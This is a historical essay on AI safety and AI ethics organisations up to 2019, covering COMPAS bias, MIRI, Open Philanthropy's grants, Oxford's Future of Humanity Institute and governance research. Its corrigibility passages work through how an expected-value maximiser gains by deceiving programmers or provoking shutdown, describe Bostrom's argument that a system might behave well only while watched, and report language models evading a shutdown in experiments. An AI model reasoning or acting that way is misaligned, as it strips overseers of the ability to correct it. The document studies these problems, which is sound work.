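# The organisations that shaped AI safety and AI ethics by 2019

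## What was at issue and what kinds of organisation took part

AI safety and AI ethics are two overlapping fields of research and advocacy about the harm artificial intelligence can do. People in AI safety try to prevent AI systems from causing accidents or escaping human control, mostly with future, more capable systems in mind. People in AI ethics study the moral and social effects of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and responsibility for automated decisions. By 2019 they worked mostly on systems already in use. Both fields have older roots in the philosophy of technology and in safety engineering, but *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates their formal beginnings to the mid-2010s. A few charities, university institutes, funders and membership bodies, the oldest founded in 2000, gave the two fields much of their vocabulary and agenda.

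### A risk score and an off switch

Many American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. One product, COMPAS, calculated a score from 137 answers drawn from defendants and their criminal records. Race was not among the questions. Yet ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, which compared scores with later charges in one Florida county, reported that 44.9 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. The vendor, Northpointe, disputed the analysis.

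Such a gap can appear without anyone intending it. Poverty and joblessness correlate with race in the United States, and a founder of Northpointe told the reporters that leaving out such factors makes the score less accurate. A defendant wrongly rated high-risk can be denied bail or given a sentence that is months longer. Northpointe did not publish its calculations, so defendants could not check them. Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to define, measure and reduce unequal treatment of groups by automated decisions. Researchers in this field ask which errors are tolerable and who bears them, while others in AI ethics ask whether a court should use the score at all.

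The safety example concerns a machine that nobody had built. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether a very capable system would let its programmers correct it. They started from the premise that a system which picks whatever action best serves its goal will, for almost any goal, do better by staying switched on and keeping that goal. Even without a survival instinct, such a system would have reason to avoid correction, because its present goal would go unmet afterwards.

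Suppose that a system's work is worth 10 points if it carries on and 0 if it shuts down on request, and that there is an even chance of the programmers pressing the shutdown button. Deceiving them lowers the value of the work to 9 points but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. Honest behaviour then has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and deception 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so a system that maximises expected points will deceive the programmers.

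The obvious remedy is to award points for shutting down, but the size of the award matters. With these numbers, deception still scores higher for any award below 7.75. If some other trick loses the system 1 point but raises the chance that the programmers press the button to nine in ten, any award above 10.25 makes it worthwhile to provoke them into pressing it. Soares and colleagues proved that such thresholds exist in their general model. In the simple case, setting the award to 10, the best score available from carrying on, removes both incentives. The researchers also wanted the system to build no successor without a working button, and otherwise to do its job. None of the proposals they examined met every requirement.

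Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley took a different approach. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a machine that aims to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. If an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to her, acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action and waiting is worth 5, because a rational person allows the good action and stops the bad one. Her choice gives the machine information about what she wants, so it does better by leaving her able to switch it off. This advantage shrinks towards zero as the machine becomes certain of her wishes, and it can reverse if she chooses badly, as a toddler travelling alone in a driverless car might if given an off switch.

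Some sceptics held that no machine would resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to want to survive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answered with a line from Stuart Russell, a co-author, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." This is a good reply to the argument as the sceptics put it, but it leaves open how closely real systems will resemble an idealised maximiser, which no theorem about maximisers can settle. Debate over the right formulation also continued. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the demand to particular circumstances, on the ground that the desirable response to a shutdown request may differ between situations.

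ProPublica's Florida case rests on records of thousands of people, while the shutdown argument rests on reasoning about what a certain kind of agent would do. People who want documented harm before spending money or passing laws will find the Florida case far stronger. People in AI safety reply that if a system could resist correction, the documentation would come too late.

### The vocabulary

Several terms need fixing, because writers in the two fields used them differently.

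"AI safety" has a modest sense and a more ambitious one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper that set much of the field's technical agenda, is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that can arise when, for example, the designers of a machine-learning system specify the wrong objective. Researchers can work on accidents without believing in machines cleverer than people, and the paper offers problems they could test on the systems of the time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Some researchers use the word more narrowly, to mean only that the system tries to do what its operator wants, so an aligned system can still make mistakes.

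In AI ethics, the same word raised a different worry. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers trace failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions and data that carry old inequities forward. In the ethics researchers' view, a system may be the problem even when it does exactly what its owner intends. For example, a court can get the predictions it wanted from the risk score and still treat people unjustly.

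The ambitious sense of AI safety depends on superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. He argued that such a machine would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A world war from which humanity recovered would not qualify, because the loss would not be permanent.

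Effective altruism is a movement whose followers try to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good, usually counting everyone's wellbeing equally. Many of them reasoned that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, so even slightly reducing its probability would be very valuable. People can reject this argument by giving less weight to those who do not yet exist, or by doubting that anyone today can change the odds. Enough wealthy people accepted the argument that the movement became a main source of donors for AI safety. Bo and colleagues report the criticism that the field's ties to effective altruism made it ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders.

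People often called the two concerns "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that these labels conflate four separate matters: how advanced the systems are, how far ahead their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For example, a present-day scoring system that entrenches inequality for generations is near-term in its technology but long-term in its effects. People still use the labels because they are convenient, and the labels do identify two clusters of people with different priorities.

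Later measurements suggest that the clusters were real and lasted. Roytburg and Miller sorted conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and with a language model, and found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties joined researchers in the same category. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to rate how much each of about 3,500 papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 percent as "disengagement". A paper can ignore the other field because its subject is narrow, so the figure is better evidence that papers usually ignore the other field than that the two fields are in conflict. The same analysis also found shared concerns, including transparency and weak governance.

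### Five kinds of organisation

What an organisation can safely say depends partly on who funds it, who governs it and who can close it. Five legal and financial forms recur among the organisations covered here.

A donor-funded charity has no owners. In the United States a board of directors, which often chooses its own new members, hires the chief executive and approves the budget. The board can vote to dissolve the charity, and any remaining money must then go to other charitable purposes. Donors have no vote as donors, but a charity that relies on a few large ones is in trouble if they leave. A general support grant, which the charity may spend as it sees fit, leaves the directors much freer than money for a named project.

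A university institute is usually not a separate legal entity. The university employs the staff, holds the grants and gifts, and places the director under a faculty or department. Even if outside money covers most of the salaries, the university can close the institute, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. In return, the institute gets students, a library and the prestige of the university's name.

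Grant-making foundations give away money supplied by an endowment or a living donor. Trustees or the donor decide how to use it, and the recipients have no say. Open Philanthropy fits this description loosely. Its staff investigated causes and recommended grants, while most of the money came from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple could have ended most of its grant-making by withdrawing their funding.

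The company-funded membership body is newer to this field. Technology companies pay most of its costs, but universities and civil-society groups also join, which makes it a multistakeholder body. The companies and the other members divide the board seats between them. No single company can close the body, but together the companies can cut off most of its funding. Critics accuse such bodies of ethics washing, meaning talk of ethics that serves to make companies look responsible and to prevent binding law.

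A professional society gets its income from members' dues, conferences and publication sales, and its members elect its leaders. Volunteers in a working group draft its technical standards, and a wider group votes on them. The standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires them. The society can end an AI programme without closing anything else, so the programme's survival depends more on internal committees than on outside donors.

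### The eight cases

| Organisation | Founded | Base | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (as the Singularity Institute) | 2000 | California | Donor-funded charity |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Oxford | University institute |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Boston area | Donor-funded charity that also made grants |
| Open Philanthropy | 2014; separate organisation from 2017 | San Francisco | Grant-making foundation, loosely |
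| Partnership on AI | 2016 | San Francisco | Company-funded membership body |
| IEEE Global Initiative | 2016 | United States | Programme of a professional society |
| AI Now Institute | 2017 | New York | University institute |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | 2017 | MIT and Harvard | Donors' pooled fund, with two university centres as hosts |

These eight organisations cover all five forms and both concerns, and they have published enough for an outsider to trace ideas and grants from one organisation to another. They also differ in focus within each concern. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at a related centre in Cambridge, placed AI Now among those studying the immediate effects of current systems, and Oxford's governance researchers among those studying the distant effects of systems at every level of capability.

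Seven of the eight organisations selected are American and the other is British. The selection leaves out the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which published its own principles in 2019, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which adopted ethical guidelines in 2017, and AlgorithmWatch in Berlin. It also leaves out civil-rights groups and trade unions, which fought over automated decisions but did not call the work AI ethics. Later research on the field has a similar geographical imbalance. Of the 93 experts whom Bo and colleagues surveyed, 47.3 percent were in North America and 44.1 percent in Europe. They recruited mainly through one association's conference, so those shares are a poor estimate of where the work is done.

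Choosing organisations that became well known creates a subtler bias. It leaves out groups that had similar ideas and failed, so the eight can look more necessary than they were.

### Four ways to shape a field

An organisation can shape a field by supplying concepts, training or moving people, directing money, or writing texts that others adopt, and each of these leaves different evidence.

The evidence that a concept shaped the field is its use by people outside the organisation that produced it. The shutdown problem is a clear example. It comes from *Corrigibility*, written by three people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one at the Future of Humanity Institute. A year later the Berkeley group cited the problem and reformulated it, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* still starts from the wording in *Corrigibility*. People who use a concept don't necessarily agree with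 it, and a concept can shape a field by giving people something to argue against.

An organisation could have influence through people, as when a researcher spent two years at an institute and then joined a company laboratory or a ministry. This influence is easy to overrate, because able people might have made the same move anyway. Money is easier to trace, because many funders published their grants. A grant that paid for most of a new research group plainly mattered more than one that added to the budget of an existing one. Even large grants in this field were small compared with what companies spent on building AI.

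Influence is hardest to judge when one organisation may have adopted another's text. By 2019 dozens of bodies had issued principles for AI, and many of them used the same words, especially "transparency" and "fairness". Two documents can share those words because one borrowed from the other, because both drew on older law or medical ethics, or because the same consultant sat on both committees. Resemblance alone is therefore weak evidence of adoption, while a citation, a copied passage or a drafter's account is good evidence.

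## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a charity in Berkeley, California, that spent much of the 2010s on the mathematics of keeping very capable AI systems under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supplied the money. "Singularity" was a name for the moment when machines would overtake human intelligence, and the founders wanted to make it happen sooner.

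### From building AI to studying its dangers

In 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, but it cancelled the project in 2003. By then Yudkowsky had concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and MIRI says it was in those years that it turned towards what people now call alignment.

The institute's stated purposes in its tax filings, collected in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, suggest a slower change. Until 2006 its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and from 2007 to 2009 it still proposed to develop a safe, self-modifying general AI. In 2008 it helped fund the launch of OpenCog, a project to build such a system. From 2010 its stated aim was to develop the theory of safe AI. The version used from 2013 to 2015 still allowed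 for the institute to build a smarter-than-human machine itself "as necessary".

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Between December 2005 and February 2006 the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations, and he joined its board of advisers shortly before the matching ended. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. The summit became an annual conference on AI, robotics, brain–computer interfaces and regenerative medicine, and gave the small charity access to well-known scientists. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, spoke in 2007, and the 2009 edition of his book cited Yudkowsky and mentioned Friendly AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

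Yudkowsky had been looking for "extremely bright programmers" since at least 2003, and he hoped to attract them by writing about rationality. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog, with his posts from Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. The posts covered AI, decision theory, morality and errors of reasoning. Many of the institute's visiting fellows had first heard of it through LessWrong, which it described as a key venue for recruitment. Several of its larger donors came to it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky serialised online from 2010 to 2015. Recruits who came through his writing had often absorbed his way of thinking before they met him, which probably made the group cohesive and kept it at some distance from academic computer science.

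The institute was better at recruitment than at management. Two former employees stole $118,803 in 2009, and an intern uncovered the theft. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, explained on LessWrong why he did not recommend the institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, gets much of the credit for making the institute more professional. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had acquired the summit. The institute took its present name on 30 January 2013, and in April it said it would do less public outreach and more mathematics.

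### The mathematics of shutdown

In 2014 the institute published a research agenda called agent foundations. Textbook theories of decision-making usually place the decision-maker outside the problem, as a chess player sits outside the board. The agenda collected problems that arise because a real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about, would be smaller than that world, and would have to reason about itself.

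One of the problems MIRI studied was logical uncertainty. A person who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give each digit from 0 to 9 a one-in-ten chance, but ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because the rules of arithmetic already determine the digit. In 2016 MIRI researchers found a method, logical induction, for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

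Nobody at MIRI expected to build a safe machine directly from such results. Nate Soares, executive director from 2015, called the aim "deconfusion". In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) compared the state of the subject to mathematicians' understanding of infinity in 1700, when even the best of them could not speak coherently about adding 8 to it. He thought researchers could not yet state the alignment problem precisely and would need to do so before they could solve it.

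The shutdown problem is an example of how the institute worked. If an agent gets the same reward for shutting down on request as for finishing its task, say 10 points for either, it has no reason to block the off switch.

This balance is fragile. If the agent stumbles on a chance to earn 20, it has reason to block the switch again. If the task starts to look hopeless, it does better by provoking someone into pressing the button and collecting its 10 points. Soares and colleagues therefore examined an award that changes with the agent's prospects, a variation on an idea that Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had developed at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. On shutdown the agent receives the score it would expect if nobody pressed the button. For any action *a*, its overall expected score is then

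E[task score | *a*, button not pressed],

however likely a press may be. The agent will now give up nothing, not even a hundredth of a point, to change the chance of a press.

But under this formula, the agent can gain by causing the button to be pressed. Suppose the task earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it first builds a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected score with the button unpressed is then 10, which raises the award for shutting down to 10. The agent gets 10 points either way, so it builds the arm.

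The arm does not affect the coin. It only ensures that the agent is shut down whenever it has bad luck, and the programmers have promised to reward a shutdown as if the luck had been good. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

The formula has another unwelcome consequence. The agent might write the software for a fleet of construction machines, and making them obey the shutdown button might take slightly more effort. The agent would not make that effort, however much damage the machines would do by running after a shutdown, because the adjustable award compensates it for any penalty the programmers attach to the damage. Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin-toss fault, but that the construction-machine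 fault was harder to fix because it follows from the balancing itself.

They also rejected the simpler idea of penalising deception. An agent with a reason to deceive its programmers would look for ways of influencing them that the definition of deception did not cover. They did not think it was enough for a machine to be uncertain about its goal either, which is the basis of the Berkeley group's off-switch model. A machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drug satisfies them most and willing to learn, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Uncertainty makes a machine defer only if the programmers have correctly described what it should be uncertain about.

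How well such models apply to real systems is still disputed. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals and damage others. An agent that values human welfare, for example, may have good reason to accept shutdown when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models evaded the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0 and 2 percent in two of them, but only to 72 percent in the third, xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown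 was happening. As the theory suggested, a system can evade shutdown without anyone programming it to want to survive. In these experiments, though, clear instructions mostly produced the compliance that the mathematicians had struggled to guarantee. The task was harmless, and the results are weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do.

### Donors and a sceptical funder

Private donors supported this work for years before any large foundation did. Thiel and his foundation remained important funders until 2015. In the winter of 2010–11, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations. By 2015 the institute's income had reached $1.6 million, slightly less than it spent.

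In 2016 MIRI received $300,000 from Blake Borgeson and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. MIRI (2016) announced the Open Philanthropy grant as its largest to date. The grant was also a disappointment, because Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy published an unusually long explanation of its decision.

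Open Philanthropy's staff had found MIRI's work hard to judge, so they asked the institute for five noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months, preferably by newer staff. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four papers, with two advisers reading each. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student supplied outside reviews. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

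Most reviewers thought the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though the outside reviewer of one paper, on software that can verify proofs about its own reasoning, considered it a real achievement. Overall, the output seemed comparable to that of "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" over one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the method the leading companies later relied on.

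Before the reviews, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion, whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were almost no evidence against the research. But a funder can do little with a claim that outsiders cannot test, and Open Philanthropy found no compelling alternative to the review. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longest, was the most favourable of the advisers. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others. His earlier work with MIRI may also have made him more sympathetic.

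The funder also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being linked to the institute if they worked on it. It still decided to give something because it was uncertain of its own judgement, few other people worked on the problem full-time, and MIRI had written about it in depth as early as 2001. The funder's staff thought a case could be made for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

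A year later Open Philanthropy gave far more. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) sets out a grant of $3.75 million over three years. The finished paper on logical induction had helped to change the funder's view. The doubts remained, and Dewey put the chance that this line of research would prove very helpful at around 10 percent. Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake can accept those odds, and so may disagree with a sceptic about the grant even if they agree about the quality of the research.

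Other donors also gave more in 2017, when cryptocurrency prices rose sharply and people who had made money from them were among the institute's largest supporters. On 27 December MIRI (2017) reported that its annual fundraiser had passed its final target and received the full $300,000 available from a matching scheme. MIRI (2018) reported that the next fundraiser, held after prices had fallen, raised $946,981 from 345 donors and missed its second target of $1.2 million.

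The institute came to depend increasingly on Open Philanthropy for funding. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for stipends to help programmers move into safety research, a grant listed in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018). In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years for general support. Spread evenly, its two general support grants then came to nearly $2.6 million a year, over half of the roughly $4.8 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2019. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

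### Research behind closed doors

In November 2018 the institute announced that it would keep most new results private unless it made a specific decision to release them. Soares wrote that MIRI had not done this earlier because of the costs, and that the policy had become workable partly because money was less scarce.

Soares's main worry was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought it would be safe to publish something like interval arithmetic, which puts upper and lower bounds on the result of a calculation and so makes it more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it cannot sort pictures of cats by itself. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. He also reported that researchers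 shied away from promising lines of thought when they expected to publish, and thought more freely at closed retreats. This is plausible, though the evidence came from people already inclined to favour the policy.

Soares conceded that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, get outside criticism and show donors that the work deserved support. Donors pressed the last point, arguing that outsiders could not tell a careful group hiding dangerous insights from a group that had found nothing. Yet if donors refused to fund secret work, they would be rewarding researchers for publishing ideas that might be dangerous. One proposal was for large donors to read the private research and vouch for it to everyone else. Defenders of the policy replied that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work when it was open, and that donors could still judge the institute by whatever it chose to publish. In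 2018 MIRI published very little apart from an accessible series of posts on agent foundations.

The private research included a search for a new basis for machine learning whose workings people could understand from the start. The work needed engineers as well as mathematicians. MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff over 2018 and 2019, and had added two by late 2018. In 2020 its leaders lost confidence that their existing research, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. MIRI had published so little of its research that outsiders had no good way to judge whether the approach was wrong or had needed more time.

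### The turn to the public

In January 2024 the institute announced in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, the kind of work it had cut back in 2013. One reader welcomed the update but wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could make the change. MIRI hired more people for communications and started a group on technical AI governance, which in 2025 drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. That September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

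Yudkowsky and the Atkinses had founded the charity to speed up AI, but by 2026 it was calling for all AI development to stop until researchers had solved the alignment problem. It said that its own efforts had failed to prevent the emergency and that human extinction was now the default outcome.

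## The Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centres

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects from 2005 to 2024. Its founder and director was Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher whose early definition of superintelligence appears above. Bostrom and his staff brought many of the ideas that MIRI developed outside academia to journals, university presses and parliaments. Two centres at Cambridge later took up related questions with different backers.

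### A three-year grant

The institute's first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom learned of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. According to institute legend, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a dinner, though Bostrom recalls no single turning point. A small part of the gift, paid through the new James Martin 21st Century School, funded a few people for three years.

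The most detailed history of what followed is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg worked at the institute from its first months, and he warns readers that the report is neither unbiased nor complete.

FHI's early work was mostly on human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to raise people's abilities above the normal range. The subject suited the staff, as Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and knew Sandberg from an online group that shared these interests. It also suited the funders, and the institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was part of an EU programme on the ethics of enhancement. The researchers wrote the papers the project required and spent the remaining time on questions they cared about more. Besides Bostrom, the institute had only three salaried researchers,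 and members of other faculties sat on its appointment panels, so its work had to be recognisable as scholarship.

Bostrom and Toby Ord published the "reversal test" in 2006. If someone thinks raising human intelligence would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. A person who rejects both changes should explain why the present level is best. Otherwise the objection may come from a preference for how things are.

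In November 2006 the institute helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog about reasoning errors and how to think about the future. Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, later took it over. LessWrong grew out of the blog, so the community from which MIRI recruited began partly as an Oxford outreach project.

The institute also brought together people who studied different catastrophes. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on threats such as asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology, and held a conference at which Yudkowsky spoke. By about 2010 most participants in the enhancement debate held fixed positions, and FHI's staff thought catastrophes and AI mattered more.

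Part of their case was that nature is a fairly small threat. If natural hazards had a 1-in-10,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, our species would have had about a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving its first 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this kind of reasoning in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* to argue that the true rate must be lower. Our survival may be misleading evidence, since anyone who asks the question belongs to a species that has survived, however lucky it was. They therefore compared their result with the lifespans of other species. The method cannot put a limit on risks from new technology, because there is no safety record for machines that nobody has built yet.

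### *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). While he wrote, FHI hired two researchers in technical AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, and a study group discussed his drafts. An early manuscript circulated at an FHI conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke.

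Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. He argued that almost any level of intelligence, in this sense, could be combined with almost any goal. A chess program doesn't start trying to lose as it gets better at chess. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose task is to increase a factory's output of paperclips. Greater intelligence would make the machine better at producing paperclips, but would give it no reason to limit production to what people needed.

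He then argued that very different goals lead to similar intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, as in the shutdown problem, and acquiring computers, energy and materials. A machine that makes paperclips and one that proves theorems could both use more of all three. Neither needs to dislike people to come into conflict with them over these resources.

A third step is that even a long record of good behaviour in testing would be poor evidence that a system was safe if it knew people were watching. A weak system with the wrong goal would do well to cooperate while its makers could still correct it. If it understood this, it might behave perfectly until it was strong enough to resist them. Bostrom concluded that researchers must solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence, since they might not get a second attempt. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who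 look for an owl chick to help them build nests, but put off working out how to tame it.

The first step shows that a highly intelligent machine could have a foolish goal, but not that engineers are likely to build one. Bostrom answered that human values are complicated and hard to specify, whereas a count of paperclips is easy to specify. The second step requires a further assumption, that the system pursues a goal over long periods and in many settings.

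Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone would need such a system. Drexler had been at FHI since 2011, and the institute published his *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019. He expected companies to develop many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Some would help develop better services. Together they could outperform people in every field, yet none would need a lasting goal of its own or a reason to seize resources.

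Bostrom had considered an earlier version of this idea in his book. He argued that even a tool must search through possible solutions to solve a hard problem, and a powerful search may find one that meets the stated criteria in a disastrous way. A tool that plans its own search may also start to act like an agent. Others add that customers will pay for a system that can run a whole project without supervision. Much therefore depends on what people choose to build, and Drexler's argument is most useful for showing that they have a choice. Sandberg thinks Drexler anticipated much about the language models that followed, though companies have since built agents as well.

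*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. The book made it much easier for FHI to raise money. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

### What the money allowed

Until then the institute had little money. Sandberg reports that from 2005 to 2016 it got 60 percent of its funding from the Martin School, 20 percent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 percent from private donors.

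| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | about £1 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | up to £13.3 million |

The percentages fit the amounts from those three sources, but they seem to leave out the EU enhancement project and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round. Public and competitive research money probably mattered more than these percentages indicate.

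Each source of funding came with its own subject matter. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were all exposed to the same mistake, because the whole industry relied on a few mathematical models of catastrophes. The researchers produced a scoring system for this risk in 2015 and then passed the work to another Oxford institute. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit". In a blunter comment that he quotes, FHI blamed its scattered output on having to chase academic grants, and warned that private donors who saw the less relevant papers might take them as a reason not to give.

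Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute a general support grant of £1,620,452, most of which went into reserves (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute*, 2017). The institute said it could now hire more flexibly because it would depend less on large academic grants. A separate £88,922 paid for Piers Millett to lead its work on biological threats.

Over three years, the 2018 award could bring in roughly as much each year as the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together had given from 2005 to 2016. It supported work on AI, biosecurity and what FHI called macrostrategy, the study of how present actions might affect humanity's very long-term future. It also paid for doctoral scholarships and a Research Scholars Programme, in which young researchers spent two years at the institute. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

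The new freedom let people work on problems that belonged to no discipline. But FHI now relied heavily on one funder, which was also MIRI's largest, and it still needed the university's permission to employ anyone. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* describes £6 million as committed up front and the rest as contingent on hiring. Sandberg reports that a large part of the award went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged, had little capacity to process appointments and later froze them.

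### The Governance of AI Program

FHI's staff came to think that a technical solution to AI safety would not be enough, because developers might not use it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had examined one reason they might not in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, precautions slow a team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner is.

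Suppose two teams are equally able and know it. If both take the same care, either can win by taking slightly less, which slightly raises the chance of disaster. The other team can then do the same. Teams will cut the most if they think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. In the model, extra competitors increase the danger. So does better information about each other's progress, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to cut corners. Real developers can also negotiate, face regulators and suffer from their own accidents before the race ends, so the model is more useful for identifying a pressure than for predicting what companies will do.

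In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up the Governance of AI Program. His *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) divided the subject into three parts. The first was the technical landscape, including how quickly AI might advance and how easily outsiders could monitor it. The second was politics, meaning what governments, companies and the public want and how they might compete or cooperate. The third was ideal governance, meaning which institutions people would choose if they could cooperate. The agenda gave political scientists, economists and lawyers questions they could work on without designing algorithms. It concentrated on advanced AI and its largest risks, and mostly left the everyday harms of existing systems to others.

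The programme's researchers also studied current conditions. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding published a report on China's AI capabilities that disputed common claims about its rivalry with the United States. The same year, researchers from FHI, Cambridge, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford. It covered uses such as automated hacking, drone attacks and targeted propaganda, and was limited to technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. The usual concern with accidents and wrong goals did not cover these harms, which come from people using AI as they intend.

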